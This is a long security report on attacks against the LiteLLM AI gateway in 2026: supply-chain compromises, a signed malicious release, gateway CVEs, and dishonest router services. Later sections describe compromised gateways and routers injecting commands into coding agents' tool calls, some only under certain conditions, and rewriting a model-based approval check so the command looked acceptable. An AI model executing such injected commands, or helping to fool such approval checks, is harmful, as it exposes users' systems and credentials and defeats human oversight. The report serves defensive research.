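The AI start-up Mercor is the clearest example of a company breached through LiteLLM. According to The Hacker News, Mercor said that the malicious versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. Other breaches in the same campaign came through Trivy. The European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission account at AWS, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

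The number of further victims depends on how one interprets the 153-gigabyte archive that Hudson Rock analysed in August. The company describes its method in *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, published on its own InfoStealers website. It linked 118,829 of the archive's 433,909 files to 2,488 corporate domains. These files are runner dumps, copies of the settings and secrets on a build machine while it was working. A single domain can account for many dumps, as Samsung's does with 17.

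Hudson Rock looked for email addresses and server names in each dump. An email address alone can mislead. One dump contained the email address of someone at the radio company SiriusXM, but the server names belonged to AdsWizz, a subsidiary. CloudSEK's analysis, published a day before Hudson Rock's, rates the strength of each match and gives its highest rating only if the organisation's own domain appears among the details identifying the machine or the people who changed the code.

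Even a correct match does not establish that anyone broke into the organisation. The evidence ranges from a name in a file to a confirmed intrusion:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A company's domain appears in a file | Some connection with the company | The SiriusXM email address |
| Server names identify the machine | Attackers copied secrets from the company's systems | AdsWizz |
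| A stolen key still works | Someone holding the key could get in | Kevin Beaumont's test at a US technology company |
| The company finds unauthorised activity | Someone did get in | Mercor |

Beaumont, a security researcher, confirmed that the data was genuine for several organisations. One of them, which he calls one of the biggest US technology companies, told him it had already replaced all its stolen credentials. He tested them, as the company's rules for outside researchers allowed, and wrote that "almost every one worked" (Help Net Security, *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack*, 2026). The company had been exposed for nearly five months, although the test cannot show whether a criminal had used the credentials.

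CloudSEK's public statements blur these distinctions. Its announcement (CloudSEK, 2026) linked the incident to more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 software pipelines, and warned that a listing did not mean an organisation had been breached or its data stolen. But the company told The Hacker News that the material consists of files the attackers captured, so somebody's data was stolen in every case. It also acknowledged that the 434,000 figure counts captured files and transfers, so the number of pipelines could be much smaller. Krebs on Security went further and reported that the LiteLLM attack had taken secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

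CloudSEK and Hudson Rock report such close file counts that they probably analysed copies of the same material. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it would be if they had worked from separate material.

Some of that material may not come from LiteLLM, as the analysis reported by SOCRadar suggested. CloudSEK says each file corresponds roughly to one run of an automated job. If so, the archive covers more than three times as many runs as there were recorded downloads from PyPI. LiteLLM might account for the difference, because companies often install packages repeatedly from local copies and version 1.82.8 could run many times after one installation. Trivy might also account for it, and Hudson Rock itself refers to "LiteLLM/Trivy data" in a follow-up on InfoStealers.

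The total could also be too low. Many files contain database passwords and cloud credentials but no company email address or server name, so Hudson Rock could not tell whose they were. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, points out that nobody can notify the owners. Hudson Rock privately warned more than 250 organisations within days of its analysis, but an organisation whose files don't identify it has to work out for itself which credentials were on its machines on 24 March.

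### The FBI notice and the arrests

In *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a notice dated 2 July, the FBI says it expects affiliated criminals to use the stolen credentials long after the theft, and urges organisations to replace every credential that the affected systems could reach. Deleting the malicious package was not enough, because a copied cloud key works from anywhere until its owner revokes it. The FBI also reports that TeamPCP collaborates with other groups, names victims on a public website and threatens to release their data. By late March, a ransomware group called Vect had announced a partnership with TeamPCP, according to the internet-services company Akamai.

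On 26 August, police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The men face 14 charges between them, including unauthorised modification of data. The older man's charges carry up to five years in prison, and some of the younger man's carry up to 20. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police call the men "principal participants" and allege that the group paid them in cryptocurrency. A Perth court refused one of them bail and set the next hearing for 18 September, according to *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* (Computer Crime Research Center, 2026).

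Australian police estimate that the whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and took over 500,000 credentials (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, 2026). The August archive contains more than twice as many domains, even though the police's organisation count covers every tool the group attacked. That count is a minimum, and it may also include only organisations for which the police have stronger evidence than a domain name.

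How much the arrests will achieve depends partly on what kind of group TeamPCP is. Australian police describe it as a highly organised syndicate. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs on Security that it is a community of skilled individuals with no single operator, and other researchers also see it as a loose alliance whose members belong to several gangs. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido does not consider the group especially sophisticated. He says its strength was quickly turning publicly available techniques into working attacks.

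Eriksen finds no sign that TeamPCP was behind the original Shai-Hulud, a worm that infected more than 180 packages in September 2025, though many reports credit the group with it. TeamPCP copied the worm later, so if he is right, it built part of its campaign on an unknown attacker's work. In May 2026 the source code of a newer version appeared online, and the group offered $1,000 to whoever used it for the largest supply-chain attack, measured by downloads of the compromised packages.

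## October 2026: a signed malicious release from LiteLLM's own pipeline

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline so that one stolen token was no longer enough to publish a malicious version. On 21 October 2026, an attacker took over the rebuilt pipeline and used it to build, sign and publish version 1.107.0, which stole credentials from the machines that installed it. According to the consulting firm Ankura (2026), nobody has established a link between this attack and TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

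### The pipeline after March

Three days after the March attack, LiteLLM's chief executive and its head of technology explained in *Security Townhall Updates* what had gone wrong and what the company would change (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). They planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a malicious scanner would have no access to publishing credentials.

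Trusted publishing replaced the stored PyPI token. A project that uses it tells PyPI which repository and automated workflow may publish its package. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity and PyPI grants it upload rights that expire within minutes. An attacker who steals all of the project's secrets gets no PyPI token, and has to run the approved workflow to publish anything.

LiteLLM's pipeline also began signing its container images with a private key, using a tool called Cosign. Users could check the signatures against a public key on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Dholakia and Jaff expected this to protect users if someone published with stolen registry credentials, tampered with files in a registry or moved a version tag after release. In each case, the attacker works outside the project's pipeline, as TeamPCP did in March.

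The new process also required human approval. An engineer could start a release, but only a special account tied to one device in LiteLLM's office could approve it. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that releases now ran through a private repository, separate from the public source code. The security vendor Penligent lists fixed version tags for container images among the changes LiteLLM announced on 30 March. Once the company published an image under a version number, nobody was supposed to be able to reuse that number for a different image.

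LiteLLM also removed about 6,000 open branches, which are parallel copies of the code that an intruder could use to run automated jobs. It hired a security firm, Veria Labs, to audit the gateway, and started paying outsiders for reports of serious flaws, with supply-chain problems in the top category.

### From a leaked key to the owner's account

The October attack began outside the release pipeline, in the LiteLLM Agent Platform, which runs AI agents that write code and propose it as changes to GitHub repositories. Dholakia and Jaffer called the platform "our biggest bet yet" in *May Townhall Updates* on 26 May. The next day, LiteLLM's developers accidentally committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the platform.

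*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes what followed. Oliver Jensen is LiteLLM's director of security, and the company treats this analysis, published on 23 October, as its definitive account. The developers quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys they needed to revoke, but they never revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit removes a file from the project's visible history but does not disable a key or delete other people's copies, and the master key kept working for four and a half months.

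On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform, which held a more powerful credential, a GitHub token from the personal account of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token carried all of the owner's powers, so whoever had it could change every LiteLLM repository and the rules that protected them. The platform needed a GitHub login to propose changes, but LiteLLM could have given it a service account (an account that belongs to a program) limited to proposing changes in a few repositories.

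Two-factor authentication did not help because GitHub's command-line program had issued this token after the owner completed the two-factor login. GitHub normally requires logged-in owners to confirm their identity again before they take sensitive actions, but it does not require this when someone uses such a token.

Over the next 11 days the attacker collected more credentials by adding automated jobs to branches of LiteLLM's internal repositories. The jobs copied out the secrets available to them, including the personal GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. LiteLLM had removed the PyPI token from its pipelines after March but had left these personal tokens where an automated job could read them, so it had only partly fixed the weakness that TeamPCP exploited.

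Before the malicious release, the attacker also got into several other internal systems, where they looked mainly for keys to AI models. This is good evidence that they wanted access to models from the start, rather than that they found it by chance in the stolen data.

Help Net Security and IT-Administrator gave a different origin for the GitHub tokens in their reports of 21 and 22 October. They repeated what LiteLLM believed at the time, that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal gateway. LiteLLM has since said that parts of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete.

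### Redirecting the release

The attacker placed a copy of LiteLLM in a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. To get malware from the copy into an official release, they had to make LiteLLM's pipeline build from it.

The attacker first tried to do this discreetly, by proposing a change to the private release repository. LiteLLM allowed very few people to approve changes there, and the attacker could not get the proposal approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the repository's restrictions and pushed the change directly.

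The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another engineer's to approve it. Approval normally required the device in LiteLLM's office, but at the start of that week the company had temporarily relaxed the rule to let any two engineers publish a release together, because it wanted to deliver bug fixes more often. Afterwards, according to IT-Administrator, the attacker used a third account to delete the pipeline's logs, which made the investigation harder.

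### How each control performed

| Control | Purpose | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | Stop one compromised step from reading another's secrets | Sidestepped: the attacker wrote new jobs to collect secrets |
| Two-factor login | Make a stolen password useless | Sidestepped: the stolen tokens needed no second factor |
| Restricted approval of pipeline changes | Stop unreviewed changes to the release process | Held at first, then overridden with the owner's token |
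| Device-bound release approval | Require someone with access to the office device | Relaxed by LiteLLM days earlier |
| Trusted publishing | Leave no PyPI token to steal | Held, but the attacker ran the approved workflow |
| Fixed image tags | Keep published versions unchanged | Held for earlier versions |
| Signing | Show that a release came from the pipeline | Worked as designed, on a malicious release |

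The attack might have succeeded even if LiteLLM had not relaxed its approval rule. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule themselves. They think the attacker used separate accounts to leave fewer suspicious entries in GitHub's audit logs.

They are probably right that the rule would not have stopped this attacker. Keeping it would have forced the attacker to make one more conspicuous change, which helps only if somebody notices. The attacker had already switched off the release repository's restrictions, and LiteLLM still learned of the attack only after the malicious version was public.

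More fundamentally, the owner's account could override nearly all of these controls. An approval rule that the owner can switch off gives no protection against a thief who has the owner's token. The device in the office would have been a barrier only if the owner had been unable to remove the requirement to use it.

The work after March still made the attack harder. TeamPCP needed a single PyPI token and could publish as soon as it had one. The October attacker needed the platform's master key and three people's GitHub tokens, and spent 11 days inside LiteLLM's systems, which gave the company a chance to detect the intrusion.

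The October release reached further than the March one because the attacker ran the complete pipeline, which publishes to the container registries as well as to PyPI. The release therefore exposed operators who used the official images, which had been safe in March.

### What the signature proved

A valid signature on a container image proves that someone with the matching private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. If only the release pipeline can use that key, the signature also shows that the image came from the pipeline. The signature does not show that the code inside is harmless, because the pipeline signs whatever it builds.

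*Verify Docker Image Signature*, part of LiteLLM's April release notes, explains how to check an image with Cosign. If the check succeeds, Cosign reports that it has validated the image's claims and verified the signature against the public key. An operator who checked the 1.107.0 image on 21 October would presumably have seen the same report and installed the malware with more confidence than someone who had skipped the check.

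The attack was revealed by the container image's provenance, the record of how it was built and from what source code. Researchers at Socket found that the record listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, with an extra hyphen. Few people would notice the hyphen, but an automated rule that accepted only images built from BerriAI/litellm would have rejected this one.

Even that rule would have failed if the attacker had put the malware in the genuine repository, which they could also write to, because the build record would then have named the right source. They may have used a copy because the malicious code would have been in public view in the genuine repository, where other developers could find it.

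Inspecting a package's contents is a separate check from verifying its signature, and it worked quickly here. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of the release's publication. The attacker had added three files to the package without changing the application's own code. The source code that LiteLLM had tagged as version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, so comparing the package with it could have revealed the extra files even though the release was signed.

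### Two hours in public

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October, in seven builds that covered Windows, Linux and macOS. The container images followed seven minutes later. TecnoAndroid gives the times at which each registry stopped offering the malicious version:

| Registry | Available from (UTC) | Until (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 | 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
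| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 | 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 | 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, cautions that these times are the maintainers' own account. The security company Wiz supports the PyPI time at least, putting the block at 13:20, three minutes off the maintainers' time. Accounts of the March attack differ by about two hours.

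LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00, well over an hour after the security companies had spotted it. It was about six in the morning on the US west coast, and the Docker Hub images stayed up longest because staff had to wake the people who had access to that registry.

This delay probably accounts for most of the exposure. If the roughly 49,000 PyPI downloads that Wiz counted came at an even rate, only about 3,000 happened in the first six minutes. If PyPI had blocked the package as soon as the first company spotted it, more than 90% of the downloads would not have happened.

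Users who pulled the container image by the tag "latest", "main-latest" or "main-stable" received the malicious release, because these tags are meant to move to each new release. Choosing "main-stable" out of caution therefore gave no protection. Users who specified an earlier version number still got a clean image.

The number of victims is unknown. Neely wrote at the end of October that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed the release. According to The Vanguard USA, the news site The Record wrote that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but that figure may just restate the download count.

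### What the malicious code looked for

Like the second malicious version in March, 1.107.0 placed its code in files that Python reads whenever it starts. Even running Python's package installer to check the installed version would set off the malware again. LiteLLM therefore told users to delete the malicious files without starting Python, then rebuild the whole environment from the previous version, 1.106.2.

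The code collected much the same host secrets as the March malware, along with saved browser passwords, cookies and payment details. It encrypted them and sent them to litellm.dev, a web address chosen to look like one of the project's own. On Linux and macOS, it also checked every hour for more programs to download.

The code looked in a gateway's database for the stored model settings as well as the provider keys. The settings show which models an organisation has configured, which could help a thief work out what each key can be used for.

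Accounts differ in how much they claim about the keys. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), citing an analysis by the security company SafeDep, says the code collects the provider keys. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* goes further, citing the first public report of the problem, and says the code dumped the tables that hold them. Socket's more cautious reading is better because the evidence comes from the code, not from a gateway that lost its keys this way.

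Encrypting the stored keys may not have helped, because the malware also copied the machine's environment variables, where an operator may keep the salt key.

KIberblick reports that on cloud machines, the code also queried the metadata service, an internal address where a machine gets its temporary cloud credentials. A thief who steals these credentials gets the machine's permissions, even if nobody ever saved a cloud password on it. A gateway that calls models through its cloud provider may need no other credentials.

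The attacker began testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours, so an organisation that first read about the attack in the next day's news was too late to prevent this. To be safe, it would have had to learn of the release, find every affected machine and replace the credentials on the same day.

### What LiteLLM changed after October

In May, LiteLLM had relied on a list of exposed keys and missed one. This time it began by assuming that the attacker had copied every credential it owned. It locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not touched. It then began revoking the tokens for all its internal systems and outside suppliers.

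On 30 October LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, which discusses why the hardening after March did not prevent the second attack, what failed in October, and what the company has changed or is committing to change. Announcements in the following weeks gave some of the specifics. On 2 November, LiteLLM announced changes to how often it publishes releases and a trial of a long-term-support version, which receives fixes for longer. The release schedule is relevant to the October attack because pressure to release more often had led LiteLLM to relax its approval rule. On 23 November it announced that Trail of Bits, a security firm, had helped harden the gateway and that fixes were on the way. It also opened a private registry, which *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) had presented as a way to deliver urgent security fixes early.

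LiteLLM also replaced its signing key on 23 October, because the attacker had controlled the pipeline that used the private key. Users then had to decide whether to trust the new public key, which reached them through a GitHub organisation that the attacker had recently controlled. A week later, LiteLLM added the new key's fingerprint to its incident report so that users could check the key against it. LiteLLM also noted that GitHub now showed the commit that changed the key as verified.

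By 15 November the company had moved to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. With this method, the pipeline creates a new key for each signature and then discards it, so there is no longer a permanent signing key to steal. An outside certificate service confirms which workflow the key belongs to, and a public log records the signature, so users can see which workflow signed a release.

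Keyless signing would not have stopped version 1.107.0. The attacker ran LiteLLM's genuine release workflow, so the certificate would have named that workflow and the signature would have been valid. The change protects against someone who copies a signing key and uses it elsewhere. Protection against a similar attack depends more on how LiteLLM limits the tokens that can alter its pipeline, and on whether someone notices when the pipeline changes.

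## Flaws in gateways and in their inspection code

Attackers can also get into a gateway through a flaw in its legitimate code, without tampering with the release pipeline. Researchers disclosed many such flaws in LiteLLM during 2026, and attackers tried to exploit several of them. Some were in the code that checks keys and runs guardrails, which organisations rely on to make their use of AI models safer.

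### Why inspection adds risk

A program that inspects text for attacks has to process whatever an attacker sends. It usually has to parse the text, and complicated parsing code tends to contain mistakes. If an attacker can use one of these mistakes to take control of the program, they get whatever access it had. Many guardrails run inside the gateway's process, so that access can include the provider keys and everyone's prompts.

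Antivirus programs had this problem long before AI gateways existed. They open files in many formats, traditionally with the highest privileges on the machine. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, found that Symantec's antivirus products unpacked compressed files inside the core of Windows. An attacker could take over a computer by emailing its owner a file, even if the owner never opened it. A year later Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a similar flaw in Microsoft's antivirus engine, which ran suspicious scripts to see what they would do. Computers without these products did not have these flaws. Few people concluded that they should stop scanning files, but Microsoft later let its engine run with fewer privileges.

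The parallel with gateways is only partial. A guardrail that searches a prompt for credit card numbers does much simpler work than an engine that unpacks files. Attackers reached the main LiteLLM flaws of 2026 through the key or address attached to a request, or through administrative functions, rather than through code that reads prompts. An older LiteLLM flaw in DepScope's list of advisories is a little closer to the antivirus cases. It let anyone crash the server, without a key, by sending input that the server parsed with an unsafe Python function.

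### A database query in the key check

A gateway has to check the virtual key in a request before it knows who sent the request. In LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, a database query used in this check included the caller's text as part of the query itself, so that text could act as instructions to the database. This flaw, a SQL injection, is listed as CVE-2026-42208 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

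An attacker could exploit the flaw in LiteLLM's gateway without a key, using only a network connection to it. They could read the gateway's database and might have been able to change it, according to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. LiteLLM says the practical damage depends on what the database holds and what permissions the operator has set. The company learned of the flaw through its bounty programme and released a fix before publishing its advisory.

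*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) describes the first attempt that Sysdig recorded, on 26 April. The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold the virtual keys, the stored provider credentials and the server's settings, and ignored the tables that list users and teams. When one query had the wrong capitalization in a table's name, the attacker tried again with LiteLLM's exact spelling. Clark infers that the attacker had studied LiteLLM's public database schema or had help from a language model.

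Clark saw no sign that the attempt succeeded. Nobody used a stolen key afterwards or created a new one. Even a successful query might not have yielded working provider keys, because a thief would also need the salt key to decrypt them, as Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains. Clark still sensibly advises operators to replace every key on any vulnerable gateway that was reachable from the internet, since the attacker also sought the server's settings, which can contain other secrets.

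LiteLLM posted the advisory on its own project page more than five days before the attempt, so the attacker may not have been especially fast. But the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database, which feeds the automatic alerts many companies depend on, only 36 hours before the attempt. Companies that waited for an alert had only those 36 hours to react.

### The sandbox for custom guardrails

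LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails in Python and test them on the server before use. It ran the test code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program away from the rest of the machine. The sandbox worked mainly by searching the code for forbidden words. The security company X41 D-Sec found that code could get past this filter by changing itself while it ran, and published the flaw (CVE-2026-40217) in *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM*.

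Code that escaped had the same access as the gateway. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, reports that the gateway in LiteLLM's default container image ran as root, the account with full administrative rights. Obsidian Security found that the function for permanently installing a guardrail did not even apply the word filter.

By default, an attacker needed an administrator's credential. Before version 1.82.0, however, an ordinary user could reach the guardrail functions through a second flaw. LiteLLM let users create their own virtual keys and attach a list of permitted functions to each. The list should only have restricted what a key could do, but the gateway also used it to grant access, so a user could obtain a key that covered administrative functions. LiteLLM closed this route to the guardrails in February by checking for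 administrator rights, then fixed the underlying flaw in April.

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* gives the best evidence of attackers' interest. Between 15 April and 24 May 2026, the company's decoy servers received 569 requests to the testing function. The senders tried 47 different master keys, including the example key printed in LiteLLM's documentation. On the first day, 520 requests arrived, all of which only tested whether the key worked and the server would run the code. In May, a smaller number tried to read the server's secrets or run commands on it. Zenity replayed two of the captured programs against a vulnerable version of LiteLLM in its laboratory, and both worked.

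The targets were decoys, so these figures include no victims. They show that requiring an administrator's credential gives little protection if the operator never changed the example master key.

LiteLLM replaced the word filter with an established restricted form of Python on 15 April, the same day the probes began. By Obsidian's dates, the first stable release with the new sandbox came a week later. Administrators could still run commands on the server after the fix, because they choose which local programs LiteLLM starts for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Obsidian calls this a trade-off rather than a bug and recommends treating access to an administrator's account as control of the whole server.

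Obsidian also showed what an attacker could do to agents after taking over a gateway this way. Its researchers added a small program that LiteLLM ran on every request but did not show in the administrators' control panel. When a developer using Claude Code through the gateway typed only "hello", the program replaced the model's answer with a command, which Claude Code ran on the developer's computer.

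Claude Code was in a mode where a model approves each action instead of the developer. The approval request went through the same gateway, so the researchers could alter that too and make the command look acceptable. A safety check offers little protection if an attacker controls the machine that carries its traffic. This was a demonstration, and there are no reports of criminals using these flaws in the same way.

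### Secrets copied into logs

In March 2026, a guardrail logging fault in LiteLLM put callers' keys into logs without any break-in. According to its incident report, LiteLLM keeps a request's headers as internal data while it handles the request, and it failed to remove them before logging a guardrail's result.

The exposure required a custom guardrail that returned the entire request, logging through the standard route, and someone with access to the logs or to a monitoring system that received them. The fault did not give outsiders access to the gateway. But a monitoring system may have many more users than the gateway has administrators, and copies of a key can remain there long after the request. LiteLLM lists the duration of the exposure as unknown.

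LiteLLM had made similar mistakes before. In 2024 Aikido reported that versions up to 1.40.5 could put authorization headers into the spending logs. Later that year, according to Intruder, the code meant to mask API keys in another log hid only the first five characters. Braintrust, whose product records the calls that applications make to models, found that its add-on for LiteLLM could store provider credentials in those records. It changed the add-on to record only settings on a list known to be safe. This is more reliable than removing known secrets because it also keeps out secrets that nobody anticipated.

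LiteLLM told users to upgrade to version 1.82.3 or later. Six days after the date of the incident report, the newest version was the malicious 1.82.7, so an operator who upgraded late to the newest release could have fixed the leak but installed data-stealing malware.

### The Host-header bypass and its two numbers

A web request specifies its target server in a field called the Host header and specifies the page or function separately. LiteLLM's authentication code identified the requested function from an address that Starlette, its web framework, had rebuilt partly from the Host header. A malformed header could make the code check permission for one function while the server ran another, so an attacker with no key might reach administrative functions.

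This flaw in LiteLLM is CVE-2026-49468, the number in the published advisory, but LiteLLM's own announcement links to CVE-2026-48710. That number belongs to a related Starlette flaw that researchers named BadHost. The advisory lists LiteLLM 1.84.0 as the fix for the first flaw, and Tenable's entry for BadHost lists Starlette 1.0.1, which checks that the header is valid. An operator who searches for only one of the numbers could miss the other flaw and its fix.

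Attackers needed no key to use the bypass, but they had to be able to send the gateway any Host header they liked. Many companies put a load balancer or a service such as Cloudflare in front of their servers, and these often reject or correct a malformed header. LiteLLM says that most deployments were unaffected for this reason. According to the CVE record, GitHub rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10, while Red Hat, which considered it harder to exploit, gave it 8.1 on an older version of the scale.

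### Which flaws attackers used

On 8 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the SQL injection in LiteLLM's key check to its public list of flaws that attackers have exploited, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. On 8 June it added another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, in a function for testing MCP connections. Anyone with a valid virtual key, even one with few rights, could use that function to run commands on the server.

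Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai then showed that BadHost could remove the need for a key. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* notes that nobody had confirmed real attackers combining the two, and that no details of the attacks behind CISA's decision were public.

| Flaw in LiteLLM | What an attacker needed | What it could give them | Fixed in | Evidence of use |
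|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in the key check (CVE-2026-42208) | No key | Contents of the gateway's database | 1.83.7 | On CISA's list; attempts from 26 April |
| Sandbox escape (CVE-2026-40217) | Administrator's credential by default; before 1.82.0, an ordinary account and a second flaw | Control of the server | 1.83.10 | Attempts on decoys |
| Guardrail logging fault | Access to logs or monitoring | Callers' keys | 1.82.3 | None known |
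| Host-header bypass (CVE-2026-49468) | No key, but an exposed setup | Administrative functions | 1.84.0 | None as of 23 June, according to CISA |
| Commands through the MCP test (CVE-2026-42271) | Any valid key; none if combined with BadHost | Control of the server | 1.83.7 | On CISA's list |

CISA's list is good evidence that attackers used a flaw, but it doesn't include the number of victims. The first-hand reports from Sysdig and Zenity are more detailed, but neither confirms a theft from a real company. The 2026 case in which ordinary keys were turned into administrator credentials showed that thefts through LiteLLM flaws do happen, but it is unknown how often.

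The June assessment of the Host-header bypass is also too old to be very reassuring. On 2 September CISA added seven more flaws to its list, including some in LiteLLM and Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). That made at least three LiteLLM flaws listed within four months.

An operator who upgraded only to version 1.83.7 fixed both flaws CISA had listed by June but was still exposed to the sandbox escape and the Host-header bypass.

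### Whether LiteLLM is unusual

Other projects have had comparable flaws. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer reported that Guardrails AI, an open-source package for checking model outputs, could run code hidden in a file of checking rules when a user loaded the file. In 2025 the maintainers of Portkey's open-source gateway fixed a flaw that let a caller choose where the gateway sent a request, including to systems on the organisation's internal network. Zenity Labs recorded attackers trying to exploit the same kind of flaw in LiteLLM.

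Older security products have such problems too. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities to KEV* reports that CISA listed the MCP flaw in LiteLLM together with one in Check Point's Security Gateway, which inspects network traffic.

LiteLLM's longer record may partly reflect closer scrutiny. Its code is public, and Obsidian's researchers picked it because it is popular and widely deployed. After the March attack, LiteLLM introduced bug bounties of $500 to $3,000, and its auditors, Veria Labs, soon found a critical flaw. When an optional login method was switched on, LiteLLM identified returning users by only the first 20 characters of their login token, so an attacker could impersonate a user by forging a token that began with the same characters. By contrast, a company that runs a managed gateway can fix a flaw on its own servers, and its customers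 may never hear of it.

Scrutiny explains why people found so many flaws in LiteLLM, but not why some were so basic. Until version 1.83.0, any user with a valid key could change the gateway's configuration. LiteLLM's maintainers also acknowledged that it had stored passwords in a weakly protected form, some as readable text, and that an attacker who stole the protected form could log in with it without knowing the password. These are old, well-understood mistakes in web software, and a security review should have caught them early. It is unknown whether competing gateways contain as many flaws, so an organisation that switches to a product with fewer published ones cannot assume it has reduced its risk.

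## Dishonest gateways, and ways to verify one

A dishonest operator can harm a gateway's users even if its code has no flaws and nobody has tampered with its releases. The operator can copy the text that passes through, violating confidentiality, or change it, violating integrity. Most of the research on both harms concerns router services, whose customers often know little about who runs them.

### Why changed answers matter more to agents

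When someone asks a model to summarise a contract, a gateway that copies the text is usually a greater danger than one that alters it, because the contract may be confidential and the reader can check a doubtful summary against the original. Gateway operators still have a motive to change what such customers receive, because substituting a cheaper model saves money. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signing models' outputs, cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. About 46% of the endpoints the auditors evaluated failed a check of the model's identity.

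Altered answers are more dangerous when the application is an agent, because an agent carries out the tool calls in an answer regardless of the accompanying explanation. An altered call can therefore do damage before anyone reads it. It can also expose data that the gateway could not copy itself, for example by making the agent send out files that were never part of a prompt.

The agent cannot recognise an altered tool call. On a direct connection, TLS shows that an answer came from the provider, but behind a gateway it shows only that the answer came from the gateway. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents trust the answer equally in both cases. An agent checks that a tool call has the right format, but an altered call can pass that check, and the agent has no copy of the original to compare it with. Users let a gateway read their traffic so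 that it can route requests, but the providers' formats do not separate that permission from the ability to rewrite answers.

Luo and colleagues tested whether such changes would pass ordinary software tests. They took fixes that five models had written for Django, a framework for building websites, and altered about 60 of them to include a security weakness. Of the altered fixes, 69% failed a hidden security check, compared with 10.5% of fixes from honest runs. About half of the altered fixes passed the project's public tests, compared with roughly 60% of honest ones. These figures don't show how many altered fixes were vulnerable and also passed the public tests, which could be as few as a fifth. In the team's larger experiment, on shorter programming problems, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness, so a developer who relied on those tests would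 have accepted them.

In the paper, a statistical test that compares a service's answers with the genuine model's flagged 54% of the altered runs, even though the researchers had matched the surrounding text to the model's style. This result only partly supports the paper's claim that nobody can distinguish altered answers from genuine ones afterwards. Such a test might expose a service that tampers often, but it cannot identify which answer was altered or stop a command before it runs.

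### What router services did in practice

Liu and colleagues tested 428 router services and caught nine injecting malicious code. They bought access to 28 paid services on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes how researchers opened an account with each service and used it to run a coding agent in a sandbox. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. They counted a service as injecting malicious code only if it turned a tool call into a command or software dependency under an attacker's control.

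They also sent planted credentials through the services, including AWS keys and the private key to an Ethereum wallet. Nobody else had a legitimate reason to use these, so any later use was evidence of theft.

| Behaviour | Paid services (28) | Free services (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection until certain conditions applied | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
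| Emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. One malicious service among 28 is too few to tell whether paid services are more honest than free ones, but it shows that a paid service can be malicious.

Theft was about twice as common as tampering in this sample, and the true number of thefts may be higher because the researchers could detect a copied credential only if someone used it. A service that stored prompts and keys without using them would have looked honest.

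The count of tampering services is also a minimum, because some services tamper only under certain conditions. One injected code only after 50 requests. Another did so only when an agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that a service can behave normally in a short test and change commands in longer sessions.

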